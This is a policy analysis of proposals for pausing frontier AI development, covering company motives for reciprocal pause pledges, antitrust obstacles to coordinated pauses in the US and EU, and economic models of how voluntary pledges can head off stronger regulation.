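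A proposal posted online for discussion in 2026 applies the idea to individual researchers. They would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers across the frontier labs did the same. The suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would show how many people at each lab had signed, without naming the labs. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

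The people signing would risk much more than a company does when it makes a pledge. They could lose their jobs, and some foreigners working in the US would then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse. Because of these risks, their signatures would be stronger evidence of what they believe. The organisers would have to confirm that each signatory worked at a lab without revealing to any employer who had signed, and the proposal has no complete solution to that.

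A walkout might have less effect each year, because a lab can get further without its staff when AI already writes most of its code. The proposal also doesn't set the number of signatures or the length of the walkout, so nobody can sign it yet.

### Why a company might make the promise

A company could have several reasons for promising a reciprocal pause, and they predict somewhat different behaviour.

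| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Accepting costs before rivals do | Refusing cheap steps that would make a pause possible |
| Reputation and recruitment | Promises that are prominent and vague | Costly precautions that outsiders never hear about |
| Protecting a lead | Offering to pause only while ahead | Offering to give up some of the lead |
| A coming share sale | Promises that fade after the sale | New costs accepted after the sale |
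| Raising rivals' costs | Asking for rules that weigh most on smaller companies | Asking for rules that weigh most on itself |
| Avoiding stricter law | Drafting or backing weaker bills | Backing bills stricter than its own promises |

Anthropic has left the most evidence, so most of what follows is about that company. It delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks without waiting for anyone else to do the same, a real sacrifice that supports the sincere explanation. The delay also served its own interests, since one of the purposes was to protect the model's weights from theft, which any company would want.

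Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, a reputation for caution can do some good even when a company wants it for selfish reasons, and employees who joined because of a promise may leave if the company breaks it. But a pledge whose condition is never met would attract the same recruits without the company ever having to pause.

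A joint pause would also suit whichever company is ahead, because it would keep the companies in their current order. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning, and Zuckerberg, whose company trails the leaders, opposes a slowdown. But Musk's company trails them too, and he supported Amodei's call. Anthropic's scaling policy is also evidence against this explanation, because one of its promises to delay applies only when the company has a clear lead, which a delay could put at risk.

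Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) draws attention to the timing of the June essay, which came only days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A warning that AI may soon build itself also advertises a company that makes AI. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a total market of $30 trillion.

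In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the November essay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading. If the sale had been the main motive, the company could have said nothing more then. Instead it announced a delay, and the share price rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence about motives, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the six-week delay to cost Anthropic much.

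### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or the strongest companies in it, bends regulation to its own benefit. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, directly accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing".

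Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies, and that whether regulation entrenches them depends on what is in it (Fortune, 2026). Some conservatives were no more receptive to the November proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

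The startup version of the charge doesn't fit those proposals well, because Amodei's five principles are aimed at companies at or near the frontier, and very few startups can afford to train a model there. Karpf's version is harder to answer, because rules that require what Anthropic already does will cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. The exceptions are proposals that go beyond Anthropic's own practice, such as the 60 to 90 day wait and the government power to block training.

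In Gan's model, the common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out their customers. Companies could therefore want a common speed limit out of self-interest, and that limit could still greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Evidence that a rule benefits the companies that ask for it does not prove that it is bad for everyone else.

A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress gave critics much better evidence. Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it considerably weaker than the FRONTIER Act:

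- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.
- To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, as the FRONTIER Act also would, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

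Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research, but he argues that overall the draft might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. That is roughly what one would expect from a company trying to avoid stricter regulation. The company may also have feared the executive branch after the June export controls, and Hashim thinks this fear shaped the draft. But a company that wants protection from arbitrary orders could ask for deadlines and appeals without making every order so hard to obtain.

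Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Anthropic had put existing proposals into legislative language because policymakers had asked to see it, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that circulating a bill shows Congress what a company is asking for, so a weak draft could become the starting point for negotiation. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

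About six weeks later, Amodei asked for a federal law that would be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The criticism may have changed the company's position, or the draft may never have fully reflected it. The next bill text Anthropic gives Congress will be better evidence of that position than either essay, particularly if it includes the power to block training.

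OpenAI has asked for binding rules too. ABC News reports that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements days before Amodei's September essay, and that it promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Asking for a law is a stronger signal than making a reciprocal pledge, because a company can't withdraw a law once it has passed, but asking carries little risk while the law looks unlikely to pass.

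### "They could just stop"

When the employees' letter on pacing appeared in July, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). His remark is somewhat persuasive because the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

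The companies' answer is the 0 in the table, and their spending commitments make that outcome worse for them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to keep growing. But Anthropic chose to sign those agreements while warning about the dangers of speed, and each one made a later pause more expensive.

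A company that paused alone would probably still reduce risk somewhat. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the speed a common rule would set, its rivals slow down partway, and the industry gets part of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. A company also has many options between racing and giving up its place, as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning and Anthropic's six-week delay showed.

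The companies have also passed up a chance to slow down together. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed. The leaders of several of these companies had called for a slowdown that month. The companies may have left speed out for legal reasons, because an agreement between competitors to slow product development can break competition law.

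## Competition law and a pause agreed between companies

A developer that decides by itself to stop training a model does not break competition law, but two developers that agree to stop together may break it, whatever their reasons.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group, because buyers end up paying more or going without, as they do when companies fix prices.

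Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like an output restriction, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products. If a court treated it as one, the companies would lose without getting to argue about safety. Customers could claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

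A reciprocal pledge like Anthropic's is somewhere between a lone decision and an agreement. The Supreme Court has said that rivals do not break the law merely by following each other's prices without an agreement. The same reasoning should protect a company that pauses after seeing a rival pause. But a public offer can be risky even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its main rival to collude by explaining on a call with analysts how it would end a price war. Anthropic's offer is about safety and sets no terms, so a similar case against it seems unlikely. A more specific pledge would be more useful to rivals who wanted to join, but it would also strengthen a legal case against the company making it.

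### Five steps and four versions

The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, which GovAI published in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
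4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett propose a risk-triggered pledge in which all developers stop related work if one developer's model fails a test, so the developer that finds the danger doesn't fall behind for reporting it. They leave open how dangerous the model has to be and how similar other developers' work has to be before it must stop. Both questions would matter a great deal to a company whose own model had passed.

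They describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead explains how the legal risk differs between them:

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Required pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes developers pause | Public pressure | A contract with each other | Separate contracts with the same auditor | The law |
| Who checks | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | The other developers | The auditor | A regulator |
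| Who decides when work resumes | Each developer | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |
| Antitrust risk | Low | High; possibly illegal per se | Lower than for a direct agreement, but real | Very low |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require developers to pause, and consider a mutual auditor the most promising option until then. They also suggest that developers could each sign up with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They imagine this would avoid the antitrust problem, but note that they are not antitrust experts.

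Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. His view seems more realistic, because US courts found that Apple had helped book publishers fix e-book prices even though each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

Felstead argues that the features that make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Developers have to commit to the pause, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defectors. A plaintiff would use each of these to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

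Alaga and Schuett advise developers who want to stay within competition law to make their commitments independently without discussing them, avoid mentioning pauses when they warn each other about dangerous capabilities, and not retaliate against companies that don't take part. A developer that followed all of this advice would have little reason to believe that its rivals would pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual monitoring and threats sustain pacing, and economists use the same mechanisms to explain what holds cartels together.

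### Whether safety is a defence

If a court applied the rule of reason, the companies would argue that the pause prevented a disaster. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

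Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* agrees that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason. The benefits that count are generally benefits to competition, such as a better or cheaper product, and fewer catastrophes would be a different kind of benefit.

AI developers could reply that their case differs from the engineers'. Felstead notes that the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. The scale of the harm and the narrowness of the restraint distinguish the cases better than the harm to outsiders does, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The engineers had banned price competition on every project, dangerous or not, while a pause under Alaga and Schuett's scheme would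 need evidence about a particular capability.

A judge might accept this, but a company's lawyers have to advise it before any judge has ruled. Joining the pause could lead to years of litigation, on top of the money the company would lose by pausing, so many lawyers would advise against it.

### Ways to make a pause legal

The simplest remedy is for the Department of Justice and the FTC to say how they would treat a pause. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in place since 2000. They opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress in July.

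Officials have since sounded unenthusiastic about a joint slowdown:

- On 15 September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).
- Later that month a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).
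- In October, after AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that the most common answer was that companies should get guidance but no exemption, which suggests that the agencies had not yet issued such guidance.

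Guidance would show companies how federal enforcers interpret the law, but customers and states could still sue. Just Security cites cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about cyber threats, but enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year.

A company can also describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states its view of the plan. This often takes months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a vulnerability but matters less for a pause agreement that companies draft before they need it. Like guidance, a letter does not bind private plaintiffs. Still, requesting one takes very little effort compared with pausing, so it is an easy way for a developer to show that it takes its pledge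 seriously.

Only Congress can give companies reliable protection from private lawsuits. An existing law on joint research limits damages to plaintiffs' actual losses and requires courts to apply the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending it to cover restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent and time-limited process.

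The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, goes further. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI in order to reduce certain security risks. These include AI that escapes human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other listed dangers. The companies would have to notify the Department of Justice first, but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce those risks.

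Supporters of the exemption have also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. In June, Representative Bob Latta drafted an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*) that protected exchanges of information for coordinating delays, whereas the July bill explicitly protects the agreements themselves. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The separate July bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

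A government could also supervise an agreement between companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can authorise voluntary agreements between competitors and give the companies involved a defence against antitrust suits. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment for the pandemic. The Act is mainly meant to support production for national defence, so an AI pause would be far from its usual purpose, and the current administration seems unlikely to try using it that way.

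States can also shield anticompetitive conduct from federal antitrust law, because courts exempt conduct that a state has clearly chosen to allow and actively supervises. The state legislators who asked the labs in September for a jointly negotiated pacing framework could try to protect that framework in this way. They would have to pass a law and appoint a supervisor, and a federal law overriding state rules on AI could remove the protection.

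Felstead calls a government mandate the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he thinks it is the least likely in the near term. Companies may lobby for such a law together, since US courts generally protect joint petitions to the government even when the result would restrict competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore jointly ask Congress to require both of them to pause, though they might break the law if they agreed with each other to pause.

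### Europe

US permission for a pause would not protect companies from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Alaga and Schuett warn that companies could break this rule even by talking to each other about plans to pause.

EU law has an exception for agreements that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used it to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling the least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. So a joint limit on products can be legal. But those companies kept competing to sell better machines, whereas a pause would stop AI developers from competing to build better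 models. The EU's competition chief also said in September that competition in AI mitigates risk, which makes approval of a pause seem less likely.

### What companies can do without a government

Developers can make independent promises, publish their test results and admit evaluators without much legal risk. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about an exemption suggests. But a pause with joint commitments, mutual checks and penalties probably needs some government action, even if only a letter. Amodei accepted this in his September plan, where he asked for government support for some kinds of coordination. A strong industry pause is therefore not a complete alternative to government action, and an administration that opposes a slowdown can obstruct such a pause just by leaving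 the law unclear.

Antitrust law also gives companies a convenient excuse not to pause, since no antitrust rule prevented any developer from pausing alone. A Just Security article, written by people who work for an institute that advised the sponsors of the Schiff and Banks bill, calls antitrust law a central obstacle to cooperation but acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may be holding companies back too.

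### The danger of collusion

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint training pause could be very profitable. Developers could keep selling their existing models and spend less on new ones, without the risk of a rival releasing something better. One of the Chamber's experts notes that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

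Companies could also abuse individual pauses. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, or that a trailing developer might do so to catch up. They recommend transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers.

The Schiff and Banks bill offers some protection against this, mainly through its strict test of purpose. A company would lose the exemption if more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. Anthropic could find this test hard to satisfy, given Amodei's remark that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage.

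*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) makes the bill's safeguards sound broader than they are. It highlights an explicit prohibition on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but in the bill's text that prohibition applies only to the part about sharing information, not the part about agreements to delay AI. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay, requires no outside evaluator and keeps the companies' notices from the public. Customers and smaller rivals might not learn of an agreement, let alone be able to challenge it.

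The Attorney General could ask a court to block an agreement that was likely to increase the listed security risks overall. Those risks include China developing AI that seriously threatens national security. An administration that believed a pause would help China could therefore try to block it, even if the companies were sincere. It could also choose not to challenge a collusive pause that it liked.

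Congress could fix much of this by extending the ban on boycotts and market allocation to delay agreements, requiring publication of the notices with sensitive details removed, and making each agreement expire unless an independent evaluator confirms that the danger remains. These conditions would do little harm to a company that wanted the exemption for safety.

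## How a voluntary pledge can head off a law

A joint pause could be legal and sincere and still leave the public less safe if it prevented a stronger law. Companies usually try to stop a law by lobbying against it, but they can also adopt modest restraints of their own so that fewer people ask the government for strict ones. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) studied this method in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* A pledge can have this effect even if the company doesn't intend it, because a sincere pledge reassures people at least as much as one made to avoid regulation.

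### What the company saves and the public loses

Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 40. If the company makes a pledge that costs 15 and cuts the law's chance of passing to 10%, its total expected cost falls to 15 + 0.1 × 100, or 25. The pledge benefits the company financially even if nobody there cares about safety, and it would do so at any cost below 30.

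Now suppose the law is worth 300 to society, after all costs, and would replace the pledge if it passed. Without the pledge, society can expect 0.4 × 300, or 120. With a pledge worth V, it can expect 0.1 × 300 + 0.9V. The two are equal when V is 100, so a pledge worth less than that leaves society worse off. In general, if the pledge cuts the law's chance from p to p′ and the law is worth B, the pledge has to be worth at least

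B(p − p′)/(1 − p′)

A reciprocal pledge can easily fail this test. For example, a pledge might be worth 250 to society and cost the company 75 if triggered, but have only a 20% chance of being triggered. The company's expected cost is the same 15 as before. Society gets an expected 50 from the pledge, half of what it needs, and its total falls from 120 to 75. The chance would have to be 40% for society to break even.

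The answer depends heavily on how much the pledge lowers the law's chances. If the same weak pledge cut them only to 30%, society could expect 125 and would be slightly better off than without it. The break-even point is 28%. A pledge that does little good is therefore harmless, or even mildly useful, as long as it barely lowers the law's chances. If it makes the law more likely, society gains from both the pledge and the law's better chances.

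### Five routes from a pledge to a weaker law

Voters may stop demanding a law if they think companies are already dealing with the problem. In an account of the research for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra describes companies trying to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary. Most voters will never read a safety framework, and they are likely to see only a headline that says a company has offered to pause but leaves out the conditions.

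Legislators can lose their sense of urgency even when voters don't, and a poll of the public wouldn't detect the change. A committee has time for only a few difficult bills a year, and a problem that the industry has promised to handle is easy to postpone.

Opponents of a law can use a pledge without believing in it. A senator who would vote against any AI regulation can point to the companies' promises instead of arguing that the risk is acceptable. This probably changes few committed votes, but it may give an undecided colleague a respectable reason to vote no.

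A pledge can also weaken a law that does pass. Legislators who lack expertise may start from what companies already do and treat the pledge as the reasonable standard. Counting how many bills pass would miss this effect. Voluntary action can also soften rules already in force. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Performance Track, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency rewarded voluntary participants with less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. An earlier agency programme had promised to treat participants and non-participants alike.

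Finally, campaigners may spend their effort on companies instead of legislators. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator who may or may not be active. Without an active regulator, the option of self-regulation helps the activists, because a boycott can get the company to regulate itself. When the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to avoid public regulation, while activists start and continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely. The option then helps the company and hurts the activists. The journal version finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. A two-year delay may be tolerable for a pollutant that accumulates slowly, but AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

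A reciprocal pledge ought to be less reassuring than a risk-triggered one, because the company openly says it will continue until others stop. Careful readers will see that the company doesn't think it can solve the problem alone, which is a reason to want a law. The pledge may still delay legislation if legislators wait to see whether the companies reach a deal.

### Bargaining under the threat of a law

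Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental policy, where governments often make voluntary agreements with polluters. They have asked when such an agreement is a good substitute for legislation, and their conclusions are more favourable to companies than the worked example might suggest.

Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator that offers a polluter an agreement, with some probability of legislation if the two fail to agree (*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, 1997; journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, 1998). They found that with a single company there is always an agreement that benefits both sides.

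To see why, suppose again that the law has a 40% chance of passing, and compare it with an agreement that is certain but only 40% as strict. The first cuts in pollution are usually the cheapest, so the agreement costs the company less than 40% of what the law would. If the first cuts also do the most good, the agreement gives the public more than 40% of the law's benefit. Both sides can then expect to do better with the agreement than by waiting to see whether the law passes. An agreement may also be cheaper to carry out, because the company can choose its own methods. Hansen (2005), in *Aspects of the political economy of environmental voluntary agreements*, mentions this as one possible reason for the popularity of such agreements.

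The more likely legislation is, the stricter the agreement a company will generally accept. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level of strictness that is best for society. Segerson and Miceli stress that this is not guaranteed, and a regulator that bargains badly can end up with much less.

The case for a bargain is weaker when applied to AI pauses. A pause that is 40% as strict may be worth far less than 40% of a full one. If three of seven developers stop, the other four may simply take the lead, so most of the benefit could come only when the last holdouts join. In that case the public might do better to gamble on a law than to accept a certain half-measure. (Pacing fits the model better, because slowing development a little probably does some good.)

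Another difference is that Anthropic wrote its June pledge without negotiating with a regulator. In the model, the regulator rejects any agreement worth less to the public than the chance of a law. A company writing its own pledge only has to offer enough to change some legislators' minds, and those legislators may accept less than the public would if it understood the terms.

Involving the government in the negotiations doesn't always solve this problem. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) describes a model by Hansen in which the regulator is politically biased while the legislature wants what is best for society. The company and the regulator can then make a deal that suits them both and heads off a better law. An AI accord between companies and a White House that opposes regulation would carry this risk, particularly if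 Congress took the accord as a reason not to legislate.

Segerson and Miceli also found that with several companies, free-riding can make an agreement less likely. A company that stays out avoids the cost and still escapes the law if the others do enough to head it off. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that when an industry faces an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, a subgroup of companies still has an incentive to take part. By contrast, *Participation Incentives and the Design of Voluntary Agreements* finds that no voluntary agreement emerges for pure public goods, whose benefits go to everyone whether or not they contributed.

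Avoiding an AI catastrophe is close to a pure public good, since a developer that never slowed down would benefit as much as one that did. But caution also brings developers some private benefits, such as a better reputation and easier recruitment, so a subgroup might still pledge to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, could restrain themselves enough to prevent a law, leaving a less careful rival bound by neither the pledge nor the law. If the pledges were reciprocal, so that members had to pause only if their rivals did, the members would keep developing too.

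### Making a campaign not worth its cost

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that consumers who want a law must spend time and money organising, informing themselves and lobbying. Companies can restrain themselves just enough that the remaining gain from a law is no longer worth that effort.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to consumers and a campaign to pass it would cost them 30. If companies showed no restraint, consumers would campaign and end up with 20. If companies voluntarily provide 25 of the 50, a law would add only another 25, which is less than the campaign would cost. Consumers therefore don't campaign, and they keep 25 instead of 20. The companies avoid a law that would have cost them more. They could have prevented the campaign by providing slightly over 20, since beyond that point it would cost consumers more than they would gain.

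In this model, heading off a law can be good for everybody, even if the companies aren't well-meaning. Consumers could still campaign for a law after seeing what the companies had done, and they would if campaigning left them better off.

Several of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. One is that consumers know what the voluntary restraint is worth. Voters judging a reciprocal pledge would have to estimate the chance that every leading developer joins and that someone can verify it, and the developers themselves disagree about that chance. In the example, voters who mistook a pledge worth 5 for one worth 25 would give up a campaign that would have left them with 20.

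The people who decide whether to campaign would also have to bear the harm. Many of those at risk from advanced AI live outside the countries where the leading developers work, and some have not been born. American voters could reasonably decide that a campaign wouldn't benefit them enough to justify the effort, even when the benefit to everyone affected would easily justify it.

In the model, companies provide real restraint, such as lower emissions, whereas a conditional pledge provides none until its condition is met. Consumers can also return to politics if companies disappoint them. That safeguard works well for pollution, which people can observe and usually reduce later, but it would help little if the first clear sign of a broken pledge were an AI system that nobody could control.

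Maxwell and colleagues also offer some evidence that the threat of regulation matters. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for that threat, and found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals as membership grew. The stand-in is imperfect, because places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who prefer cleaner companies. But the finding fits a common view among economists that voluntary measures work best under a strong threat of regulation (reviewed in Segerson 2018). If that view is right, a pledge that removes the threat would also remove much of the company's reason to keep the pledge.

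### When nobody can enforce the agreement

Glachant drops the assumption that companies keep their agreements. Nearly all such agreements are non-binding in practice, so if a company breaks one, the regulator can only ask the legislature for a law, which takes effect later. The company therefore compares the cost of complying now with the discounted cost of a future law. It may even sign an agreement it never intends to keep, just to postpone the law.

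The legislature in this model is imperfect too, because the company can offer it campaign contributions in return for a weaker law. By weakening the law, lobbying makes an agreement look better by comparison, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking the agreement, so the company will keep only a modest one.

A simple case shows how these effects combine. Let safety effort B be worth B to the public and cost the company B²/2, so that the ideal level is 1. Legislators put weight w on public welfare and 1 − w on campaign money. Under Glachant's equations they pass a law requiring effort of w, and the law costs the company w/2 in total, including its contributions. If the company values a cost in the next period at δ times the same cost today, it will keep a promise of B only if

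B²/2 ≤ δw/2

The strictest promise a company will keep is the square root of δw. If w is 0.5, the law would require 0.5. A patient company, with δ at 0.9, would keep a promise of up to 0.67, which is stricter than the law, while an impatient one, with δ at 0.2, would keep a promise only up to 0.32. In this example, the best credible pledge is stricter than the law whenever δ is greater than w, but it always falls short of the ideal.

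A pledge can be stricter than the law because the company saves what it would have spent on lobbying. But this assumes the regulator knows how patient the company is and asks for the strictest promise the company will keep. Glachant's overall results are more mixed, and he recommends using voluntary agreements very selectively.

Frontier developers have unusually strong reasons to discount the future. A company that expects the next two years to decide who leads in AI has little reason to fear a law passed in three years. In the model, this means a low δ, so the threat of later legislation would only get the company to keep a weak promise. The company might also expect to be too important by then for Congress to punish, which the model leaves out. A company that feared a catastrophe as much as its leaders say they do might keep a strict promise even without the threat of a law.

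### Experiments on support for regulation

The models assume that voluntary measures change what people demand from government. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, few scholars had asked whether corporate initiatives change voters' preferences, with Malhotra and colleagues a notable exception.

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental regulation. They recruited the activists with the help of Audubon, a bird conservation organisation. Each group learned about companies that had joined voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

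The result for officials and activists is the most worrying, because they know more than most voters and have more influence over what becomes law. It suggests that a pledge can make people in government, as well as the public, feel less urgency. But the officials were answering a survey, without pressure from lobbyists or party leaders, so the effect on their votes could be larger or smaller.

The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined. A pledge by one AI developer, such as Anthropic's in June, should therefore do less to head off a law than a joint statement by all the leading ones. The White House accord of September 2026 comes much closer to covering the whole industry, and its terms are modest. Malhotra and colleagues also see limits to private regulation as a political strategy, and the difficulty of getting every company to join is surely one of them.

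According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, researchers there and at Fordham University tested a similar effect in six experiments published in 2019. They asked people whether they would implement a carbon tax, usually of $40 per ton. Some participants could also choose, or had already considered, a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The researchers ran similar tests with a tax to expand social security and a nudge to save for retirement.

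| Participants | Policy | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people | Carbon tax, ordinary description | 72% | 63% |
| | Carbon tax, description stressing household costs | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people | Carbon tax with a green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| | Carbon tax with a retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
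| 1,208 people | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| | Social security tax | 59% | 41% |
| 641 alumni of a public policy school | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| | Social security tax | 64% | 54% |
| 757 people | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% |

The effect is fairly consistent in direction but varies a lot in size. It averages 0.3 standard deviations across the environmental experiments, which is usually considered small to moderate. A direct repeat of the first experiment, with about twice as many people in each group, produced a drop of 8 percentage points instead of 15. The smaller drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The drops were also not significant in the version that stressed household costs, among the alumni asked about social security, or in the last experiment in the table.

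A retirement nudge had no effect on support for a carbon tax, so people were not just reluctant to choose two policies at once. They seem to have treated the green nudge as a substitute for the tax because it addressed the same problem. Considering the tax first, however, did not reduce support for the nudge.

Participants rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, and often more effective, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the final experiment, telling them how small the nudge's effect was brought support for the tax back up to 72%. Support for the nudge was 79% with that information and 82% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful. Telling people that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes restored support for the tax about as well.

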